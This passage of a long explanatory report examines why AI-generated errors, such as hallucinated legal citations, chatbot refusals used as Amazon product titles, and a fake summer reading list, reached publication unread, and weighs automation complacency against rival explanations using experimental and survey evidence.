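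Lawyers who used a specialised product can more plausibly claim ignorance. Vaquill reports that a lawyer in one appeal admitted using CoCounsel, which is part of Westlaw. The court replied that even tools from trusted legal technology companies carry a risk of errors. In a lawsuit against Google, a declaration cited a nonexistent criminal case, and Charlotin lists the tool as Bloomberg Law, a legal research and news service. According to his entry, the judge found that the error was inadvertent and came from relying on Bloomberg, and refused to impose sanctions.

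Ignorance of AI explains why a lawyer was not suspicious, but it doesn't fully explain why the lawyer cited a decision without reading it. Lawyers had good reasons to read decisions before chatbots existed, because a real decision may have been overturned on appeal or may differ from what a summary suggests.

LoDuca gave the second explanation, that he had relied on somebody else. Lawyers can often reasonably rely on colleagues, and large cases would be impossible otherwise, but a lawyer who signs because a colleague did the research has not checked it. The explanation may also be false. Vaquill describes a Colorado lawyer who discovered the invented cases before a hearing, did not tell the judge, and falsely blamed a legal intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day, most of it on probation.

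The third group of reasons is lack of time, including illness and family emergencies. These are plausible because looking up every case takes longer than asking a chatbot for a list. But in the Mata case, Schwartz had obtained an extra month to answer Avianca's motion, and he still did no research outside ChatGPT except for a failed attempt with Fastcase, where he confirmed two of the cases.

Some lawyers say instead that they filed the wrong version. WYSU reports that one told the justices he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. He denied having used AI. The justices did not believe him and referred him for discipline.

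Lawyers give all these explanations to judges who are deciding how to punish them, so they have reason to choose whatever sounds most forgivable. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases that ended in sanctions. In many of them, judges noted that the simplest way to reduce a penalty was to admit using AI. That may encourage lawyers to be honest about using AI, but they can still exaggerate how much checking went on.

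Lawyers have less excuse after they are accused of citing fake cases, because they then know that their citations could be invented. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, who cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. In an Oregon case, according to Vaquill, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, which the judge called a coverup. Both sets of lawyers apparently treated the citations as errors to delete, when they should have redone the research.

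### A large firm with a review procedure

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's best-known law firms, advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the motion contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code.

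The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Particle.news' *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Bankruptcy Filing* reports about 40 problems, including invented cases and quotations. On 18 April Andrew Dietderich, co-head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring group, apologised in a letter to the judge. Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) quotes his admission that the errors included AI "hallucinations".

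Sullivan & Cromwell already had rules meant to keep hallucinated material out of its court filings. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the firm's statement that it "maintains comprehensive policies and training requirements" on AI. Particle.news reports the firm's explanation that people had not followed its AI rules or its citation checks. According to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*, the firm also admitted that its standard review then failed to detect the errors.

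The reviewers may have missed it because they read the motion for its argument, as LoDuca read his for style, and assumed that someone had already checked the citations. They may have had little time, since it was an emergency motion, or they may not have read all of it. The public accounts don't show which explanation is right, but a lack of resources is hard to blame, because the text of the Bankruptcy Code is easy to get and a firm like this has many people who could compare a quotation with it.

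This filing is evidence that a review procedure is not enough to prevent such errors, though a single filing is not evidence that large firms make them as often as small ones. After the letter, the firm replaced the motion with a corrected version. It also reviewed its other filings in the matter again and found no further errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

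### Two orders that judges withdrew

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both in October to ask whether they or their staff had used AI. Both said their staff had.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. According to Grassley's letter, the opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that were not in the sources it cited. Defence lawyers wrote to Neals about the errors on 22 July, and he withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone, although the judge's staff had instructions not to use it that way.

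Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a case brought by a teachers' federation. According to MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties, misquoted a statute, and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together information from the court file.

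Of the errors in these cases, wrong party names are the most like leftover chatbot text, because anyone who knows who is suing whom can spot them without legal research. The clerk who drafted the order and the judge should both have known who the parties were. If either had read the order attentively, the court probably would not have issued it with the wrong names.

Both judges said that draft opinions in their chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation checks, but that in each case somebody had entered an early draft on the court's public record before the review took place. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight". By their account, the errors got through because the reviewers never saw the drafts.

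In their letters, the judges do not say who put the drafts on the record or whether they had read them first. The letters also cannot be treated as fully independent accounts, because they are dated a day apart and several sentences are almost identical, including one that calls the ruling "a draft that should have never been docketed". The judges may have shared a text or had help from the same people, though their explanation could still be true in both cases.

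Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) observed that the letters raised questions about how closely judges examine documents issued under their names. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley said that the staff's role helps explain the errors but "ultimately doesn't matter", since a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

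Both judges then tightened their procedures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals put the ban on AI in writing and strengthened the review. Wingate now has a second law clerk review every draft independently, and requires staff to print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Staff would discover an invented case when they could not find it to print. But if the July order went out because somebody posted it before the review, a second reviewer would not have prevented that. Wingate's staff would also need a way to stop anyone from posting an unreviewed order.

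## Was anyone meant to read the product listings, news pages and reports?

Probably nobody was meant to read the Amazon listings of January 2024 that had a chatbot's refusal as their title before they were posted, because the sellers' software seems to have sent text from an LLM straight to the shop. At the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* and the consulting firm Deloitte, people were supposed to read the text, but they either skipped it or missed the errors. The *Chicago Sun-Times* had both problems, because a freelance writer didn't check a list of books and nobody at the newspaper looked at it before printing.

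### Furniture named after a refusal

One of the Amazon products was a brown dresser whose name began "I'm sorry but I cannot fulfill this request" and went on to mention OpenAI's use policy. According to the listing, it had two drawers, but the picture showed three. Tangermann's *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names* also describes a hose, a bamboo lounger and a recliner with refusals for names. The description of a set of six outdoor chairs recommended them for "[task 1], [task 2], and [task 3]".

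Some of the names included the reason for the refusal. The hose's name contained an apology that the task "requires using trademarked brand names". Tafani's *Amazon products called “I cannot fulfill that request”* reproduces an Ars Technica report of a refusal to promote "a specific religious institution". Another product's name was a complaint that the chatbot could not do the task "without the initial input", according to The Washington Post, as cited in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 625*.

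The same kind of title appeared on eBay, according to ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request*, and similar phrases appeared in posts on X. Amazon removed the listings that journalists had asked about and said it was "further enhancing our systems". ChannelX reported that Amazon had also filtered out similar titles.

### How a refusal becomes a title

ChannelX, a news site for online sellers, explained that people who list in bulk were using AI to write thousands of titles and descriptions and putting them all live without catching the errors. Such a process typically works like this:

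1. The seller has a spreadsheet with one row for each product, giving its brand, material, colour and size.
2. A program puts each row into a standard request, such as "write a title with words that shoppers search for", and sends it to an LLM.
3. The program copies whatever comes back into the title column.
4. The program uploads the spreadsheet to the marketplace, which turns each row into a listing.

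If a row contains a trademark, the LLM may refuse to write a title, and if the row is empty, it may ask for the missing details. The program receives either reply as ordinary text, in the same place as a title. Unless the programmer has added a check, the program copies the reply into the title column, where it becomes the product's name.

The full titles fit this explanation. One product title quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *I cannot post this link it goes against OpenAI Use Policy* (2024) begins with "haillusty", apparently a brand name, followed by the refusal, a colour and what looks like a measurement. In the hose's title, the dimensions come immediately after the refusal. A program that joins columns of data would add a size to an apology, which a person typing a title would be unlikely to do. The bracketed tasks could have come from an LLM that was given too little information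 about the chairs, or from a template that the seller's software failed to fill in.

This is an inference from the titles, and some sellers may have pasted them in one at a time. A seller who reads little English might see a refusal and not recognise it. But the largest sellers could not practically have read everything. ChannelX found one of the titles in the shop of an eBay seller with 360,000 listings. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

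Such a seller also has little reason to read the listings. One absurd title may lose the sale of one item, and ChannelX points out that sellers with meaningless names can open new accounts if Amazon closes the old ones. The refusals are therefore good evidence that the process had no reading step, but weak evidence that anyone was inattentive. Somebody still decided to publish without a reader, but made that decision once for thousands of texts.

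It is less clear whether anyone at Amazon was meant to read the listings. In its statement, Amazon stressed that it requires sellers to provide accurate listings, which leaves the reading to the sellers. Filtering out known refusals, like the phrase checks at journals, doesn't replace having someone read the text.

### Amazon's own listing tools

Amazon has since added a way for sellers to generate listings in bulk. According to its guide for sellers, they can upload a spreadsheet with minimal information and have AI turn it into draft listings. The tools can generate more than 70% of the required product details, including whether a product needs batteries. The seller then reviews, edits and submits the drafts.

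In this process, sellers are meant to read the AI's text. By using it, they agree that they have "reviewed it" and that it is accurate, complete and lawful. The agreement establishes who is responsible for mistakes, but a seller with thousands of drafts can agree without opening them. Amazon says it measures the quality of AI-assisted listings with automated scores, manual audits, seller feedback and acceptance rates. These could reveal a bad listing, but only the audits involve someone at Amazon reading it.

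In another Amazon experiment, a business owner who could have spotted mistakes in the listings for her products had no chance to read them before they appeared. Sarah Burzio runs a stationery business and doesn't sell on Amazon. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that she discovered the listings only when she noticed orders from Amazon addresses around Christmas 2025. An AI tool had generated the listings automatically, and Amazon was buying from her on its customers' behalf. The listings weren't always right, and people began to complain.

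### A newspaper section without an editor

On Sunday 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* came with a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Its reading list named real authors, but ten of the 15 books it recommended did not exist, according to CBS News' *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist*. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* gives the example of *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller supposedly by Andy Weir about a conscious AI system.

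Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, produced the guide for King Features, a Hearst company that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. He told Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, that he asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and didn't check its answer. King Features apparently accepted his first draft without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reported that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing the guide.

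Nobody at the Chicago Sun-Times was responsible for reading the AI-generated summer guide it printed. An executive at the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had never reviewed the sections it bought from King Features. "We falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this," he said. According to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, the newspaper's circulation department made the deal to save money. Melissa Bell, the chief executive, later listed her own quick approval of the deal among five human mistakes that led to the error.

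An editor could have read the list and still approved it, since the invented books sounded as plausible as invented references do. In a comment on Miller (2025), *Sun-Times in AI flap (Updated x2)*, someone who had read the guide that Sunday night said the writing had seemed generic and AI-like, but they had wondered whether they could tell the difference.

Checking whether the books existed would have worked much better than reading the text. An editor who looked up one of the 15 books at random would have had a two-in-three chance of picking a fake. Looking up two would have raised the chance of finding at least one fake to about 90%, since the chance that both were real was 5/15 × 4/14, or just under 10%.

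There was plenty of time to check the guide. Buscaglia put it together in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025). The *Inquirer* printed it on 15 May, also without involving its newsroom. Four days later, on the evening of 19 May, a book blogger known as Tina TBR pointed out the fake titles.

Buscaglia took full responsibility and said he was "completely embarrassed". He told Beres and Warzel that he freelanced late at night after his day job, and that he had seen rates as low as $15 for 500 words. The late hours and low pay may explain why he took a shortcut, though looking up 15 books takes only minutes.

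King Features stopped working with him, saying he had broken its strict policy against creating content with AI. The *Sun-Times* did not charge subscribers for the section and removed it from the digital edition. It also assigned a new standards team to review licensed material with newsroom editors, a check that had been missing.

### An offer at the end of a news report

On 12 November 2025, *Dawn* printed a business report on Pakistan's car sales with an extra paragraph at the end. It began "If you want, I can also create" and offered an "even snappier" version with "punchy one-line stats" and a layout ready for an infographic. Readers of the printed newspaper noticed the mistake, and it quickly spread on social media (Mothership, 2025).

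The newspaper admitted the same day that somebody had used AI to edit the report. In a note under the online version of Dawn's *Auto sales rev up in October* (2025), the editor called this a violation of the newspaper's AI policy and said the matter was under investigation. The newspaper printed a similar apology, Dawn's *Regret* (2025), the next day. Neither notice names the person who used the AI or the person who approved the page. The known consequence was embarrassment, made worse because *Dawn* had published rules against this use of AI.

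If the editor's account is right, a journalist may have written the report and known every figure in it before a chatbot changed the wording. Probably nobody read the end of the edited version. Chatbots put such offers at the end of an answer, where someone who checks only the opening paragraphs won't see them.

Unlike the *Sun-Times*, *Dawn* had promised in its AI policy that all AI-assisted content "will go through careful human review". The policy also bans using AI to write or edit news stories, which can undermine that review. A journalist who has broken the ban has a reason to hide it, and colleagues who don't know about the AI can't give the text the extra review. But they didn't need to know about it to notice a paragraph offering to rewrite the article. Somebody also had to fit that paragraph onto the printed page, though a page designer may look only at how much space the text takes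 up.

### A report that Deloitte said it had reviewed

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system for penalising welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte's final report, dated July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

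Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the media, Fortune (2025) reports. On 22 August a journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a list of them, which appears in documents the department later released. Deloitte's report cited an invented book, attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, on five pages. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney, which the journalist said argued against the kind of system Deloitte had cited it to support. The department told Deloitte in a separate email that in three places the report gave *Amato*, a case about welfare debts, the citation of an unrelated migration case.

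The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used it to summarise a legal case "for formatting purposes" and to complete and format citations. It accepted that this had probably contributed to the errors. As with the retracted *PNAS* commentary, whose authors had asked Copilot to format their references, the work may have seemed too clerical to need checking.

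Deloitte gave two accounts of its review. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, it said that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and had corrected some errors but not all. In October its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised to the employment department because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). In the first account, staff read the text but checked it badly, while the second suggests that they skipped part of the required review. Both could be true if the reviewers did less than the firm's rules required.

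The department also missed the errors before publishing the report. Its officials presumably read it for the findings, and they had paid Deloitte to get the references right.

Deloitte said that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. If so, the findings never depended on the invented works, which may be one reason nobody looked them up. An author who has already made an argument can add a source to support it without reading more than the title.

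The department demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte repaid it, according to CFO Dive. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that by December the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers. Deloitte had carried out what it called a comprehensive independent review, directed by its chief risk officer, and sent a corrected report in September. That version needed further corrections in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), though these may have been unrelated to AI.

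### Who was supposed to read

Even editors who work on every text can miss errors. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, reports that the technology site CNET published 77 financial explainers drafted by an AI tool. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After an audit, CNET corrected 41 of the articles, though only a small number needed substantial changes. The editors had clearly read the articles but had not checked them well enough.

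In the four main cases, people outside the organisations noticed the errors after publication:

| Case | Was a reader assigned? | Did that person have reason to read? | Who caught the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon listings | Probably not by the sellers; unclear at Amazon | Very little for a bulk seller | Social media users and journalists |
| *Sun-Times* reading list | The writer was; nobody at the newspaper was; unclear at King Features | Yes, though he was working late after a day job | A book blogger |
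| *Dawn* car sales report | Yes, under its AI policy | Yes, but colleagues may not have known about the AI | Readers of the printed newspaper |
| Deloitte report | Yes, under the firm's policies | Yes, the client was paying for assurance | A university researcher |

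## Is this automation complacency or something else?

Automation complacency probably explains some of these cases, but it fits few of the best-known ones. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its error rate warrants, so it can only affect someone whose job includes monitoring. Experiments have found that people often accept wrong answers from chatbots, and many users admit they don't check everything. But ignorance, low personal risk and trust in someone else's checking explain much of the published record at least as well.

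### Complacency and bias

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines in aviation long before chatbots existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias, two problems that researchers had usually treated separately.

Automation complacency occurs when an operator who is supposed to catch a machine's errors monitors it too little, usually because it has worked well so far or because other tasks need attention. Automation bias occurs when a person making a decision follows the machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this bias produces errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

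An editor who used to read every AI-written summary closely might start skimming them after two hundred in a row were fine. This is complacency if the summaries still contain enough errors to justify close reading. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents and never opens any of them shows automation bias, even on the first day of using it. Both may pass on an invented case, and the finished document would not show which of the two was the cause.

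### Why people watch a steady machine less

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people spent four 30-minute sessions at a computer flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine detected only some of these, and the participants had to notice the rest. The share it detected stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

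After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So complacency depended on both having other work to do and using automation that behaved steadily. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

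A likely reason is that people direct their limited attention to where it makes a difference. An aircraft drifts off course if nobody steers it, but its instruments usually look the same whether or not anyone is watching them. If an automated routine performs worse every so often, people keep in mind that it can fail.

When errors are rare, reviewers get few reminders to look for them. Suppose someone reviews 50 AI drafts a week. If one draft in 20 contains an error, the reviewer has two or three chances a week to find one. If one in 500 does, the reviewer has one chance every ten weeks, and someone who misses half of the errors will find one about every 20 weeks. Every clean draft makes the reading seem like a waste of time. A reviewer who misses an error also thinks that draft was clean, so a careless reviewer will think the tool is better than it is.

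Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. Holding people accountable may work better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, the task, and the interface.

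The flight experiment is only a rough guide to how people read documents, because people can put off reading a document until they have time. Competing work can explain why an author reads a draft too fast, but it is a weaker explanation when the author has months and never reads the draft at all.

### Accepting a chatbot's wrong answer

Newer experiments test automation bias with chatbots. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think it costs 10.

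Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. These participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it gave the wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

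| Help available | Puzzles solved |
|---|---:|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| Chatbot set to give the wrong answer | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which means adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. The experiment is good evidence that people leave AI answers unchecked, even when a check would take seconds. It doesn't measure how often people pass on text unread, because the participants read at least enough of the output to copy the answer.

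In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed them more than half the time. Because the same participants got both the money and the feedback, the result doesn't show which helped.

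*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how feedback affects whether people follow an LLM. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an LLM, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the reliable LLM 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the LLM that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

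Authors who paste in a chatbot's references mostly get no feedback. Nothing happens when they submit an invented reference, and any complaint may come months after publication. By then they may have used the same method for several more papers.

Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the LLM in the first conversations, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of mistakes. This doesn't fit the usual account of complacency, in which operators gradually become less watchful because a machine has a good record. The participants trusted the LLM before it had any record in the experiment, though many had probably used chatbots before.

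Some experiments have found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US public with West Point cadets on a pattern-matching task, and classed only 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets as following incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI system. They replaced a correct judgement with the system's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). That figure is not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, because the 560 include assessments in which the system was right.

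Participants' lack of interest in the task may explain some of the high figures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. When experts did tasks like their real work, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

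Expertise doesn't always protect people, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The participants were experts doing a familiar task, and most of them followed advice they could have recognised as wrong, although a hospital might not keep using a system that made so many errors.

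### Doctors who edit AI drafts

Doctors who use an LLM to draft replies to patients are closer to the authors and lawyers discussed here, because they receive finished text and have a clear duty to check it before sending it under their name.

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, had 20 primary care doctors review AI-drafted patient portal messages in a simulation. Some of the drafts contained errors inserted on purpose, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of those drafts unchanged. Some doctors may have read a draft and agreed with it, so the result measures missed errors and doesn't show how many drafts went unread.

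Emergency department doctors did better at catching an error that nobody had planted. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts of discharge notes. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Six doctors each edited it, and all but the least experienced removed the invented treatment. The audit also found six drafts that left something out. When the same doctors wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36, so the omissions that remain in a finished note can't all be blamed on the AI draft.

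Doctors also seem more selective in practice than in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts, and that the drafts nearly always needed editing. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. When editing takes longer, a doctor can save time only by writing the reply personally or by not checking the draft properly.

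### What users say about their own checking

The best survey of how much people check AI output is *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), which covered 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Fifty-six of them used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mainly discharge summaries and letters to other doctors. On average, these users said they checked 70.3% of the outputs line by line.

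These users knew that the tools make mistakes. Almost three-quarters were worried about factual errors, and 36 of the 56 had seen at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Those 36 said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. Users with more trust in the tools checked less. This is consistent with complacency, in which people check less when they trust a tool and resume some checking after they see it fail.

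But Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that users might sensibly be checking the drafts most likely to contain errors and skimming the rest. An AI-translated letter about an appointment may not need as much attention as a list of drug doses. The survey can't distinguish this from complacency. People may also have read a draft without checking it line by line. And they may overstate how much they check.

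*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar link with trust. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. The first result could mean that trust makes people careless, or that people trust AI with the tasks that need little thought.

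The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, ran a much larger survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% is a share of people, so it can't be converted into a share of AI text that goes unchecked. It could include someone who accepts a chatbot's recipe without checking it but checks every work document.

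The same survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), suggests that training will not automatically make people check AI output more. People with some AI training or education were almost twice as likely to trust AI as those without. Training may cause some of that trust, or people who already like AI may be more likely to sign up. A course that teaches people how to use a chatbot could make them more willing to rely on it, unless it also covers what to check.

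### When it makes sense not to read

Nobody can check everything, and people sensibly skip some reading. Four quantities determine whether reading an AI draft is worth a person's time:

- *p* is the chance that the draft contains an error.
- *d* is the chance that reading will catch the error.
- *L* is the loss to that person if the error gets out.
- *c* is the cost of reading.

Reading is worthwhile if

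*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose it takes two minutes to read a draft, reading catches half of all errors, and an error that gets out costs the writer an hour to put right. If one draft in ten has an error, reading saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes on average, which is more than it costs. If a better model makes an error in only one draft in 50, reading saves 0.6 minutes, and the writer may as well stop. (All these figures are made up.)

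A writer who stops reading drafts for this reason is not complacent, because complacency means monitoring less than the error rate warrants. The writer is complacent if a run of good drafts has made the error rate seem like one in 50 when it is still one in ten. An observer who sees only that the writer has stopped reading can't tell which is the case without knowing how often the model is wrong.

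The calculation leaves out other people's losses. Suppose each error also wastes ten hours of other people's time. At one error in 50 drafts, reading a draft takes two minutes and saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 660 = 6.6 minutes across everyone, but only 0.6 of those minutes are the writer's. It is then rational for the writer to skip the reading, even though this is bad for everyone else. Remembering the model's failures better or having a longer attention span wouldn't change the decision.

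The calculation comes out differently for lawyers. If a chatbot invents a fifth of its references, roughly the rate in the GPT-4o experiment that Naddaf and Quill described, the chance that ten references are all real is 0.8 to the power of ten, or 11%. Even if it invents only 2%, the chance of at least one fake is 18%. Looking up ten cases takes perhaps an hour, while a fake can lead to a fine, public embarrassment and a lost client. A lawyer who knew these odds and cared about the result would look up the cases.

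The effort of checking matters as well as the risk. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking that a case exists is easy compared with doing the legal research, but checking that it supports the argument means reading it, and by then the lawyer has done much of the research that the chatbot was meant to replace.

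### Complacency and its rivals

The possible explanations lead to different expectations about who makes these mistakes and when.

| Explanation | What one would expect | A case that may fit |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | People check less after a long run of good output, especially when busy | Hospital staff who check some drafts and not others |
| Automation bias | People use the output instead of looking things up, even the first time | The brief in *Mata v. Avianca* |
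| Ignorance that LLMs invent sources | Mistakes become rarer as the news spreads | The same brief, and people without lawyers |
| Fraud | Papers full of invented material, from authors who don't answer questions | The contaminated-land paper with a button label |
| Writing in a second language | Stray English phrases survive, but sources are no less real | The *Toxins* paper that ChatGPT had polished |
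| Time pressure | Mistakes cluster among overloaded people and near deadlines | Pasted peer reviews |
| Little cost to the person | Less checking where others bear the loss and penalties are rare | Bulk listings on Amazon |
| Reliance on the next person | Mistakes pass several people who each think another has checked | The *Sun-Times* summer guide |

Ignorance explains the *Mata* brief well. Steven Schwartz was new to ChatGPT, so he couldn't have become complacent after a run of reliable answers. He used it in place of a search engine, which is automation bias based on a false belief. Three years later, most of the hospital users knew about AI errors and still left some drafts unchecked, so ignorance of the general problem can't be the whole explanation. People may still be ignorant of particular risks. The researchers who had Copilot format their references for *PNAS* perhaps knew that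 chatbots invent papers, but didn't expect one to replace titles they had already chosen.

Fraud explains some of the papers with invented references, but probably not most, because most contain only one or two. In cases of fraud, complacency isn't the explanation, since someone who buys a place on a paper never meant to monitor how it was written.

Writing in a second language can explain why an author misses a button label, and perhaps why authors send their text through a chatbot at all. It doesn't explain the mistakes of the American lawyers, who were writing in their own language. Nor does it explain why any author would leave a reference unchecked, since searching for a title takes the same effort whatever language the author grew up with.

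Experimental support for time pressure, a popular excuse, is mixed. Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. When the chatbot was wrong, these people followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without a limit. The hurried participants did worse because those who rejected the chatbot's answer were less likely to find the right one themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, too, the frequency of automation bias stayed at about 7% under time pressure, though the resulting errors were larger.

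However, a 30-second timer does not closely reproduce the pressure on a reviewer with five papers to review by Friday. The timer leaves people with one task, and the flight experiment suggests that attention lapses because of competing tasks. Many ICML reviewers who admitted improper LLM use blamed their workload, which fits the flight experiment better than the puzzle experiments. But haste can't explain every case, since Schwartz had an extra month and the *Sun-Times* guide was finished about three months before it appeared.

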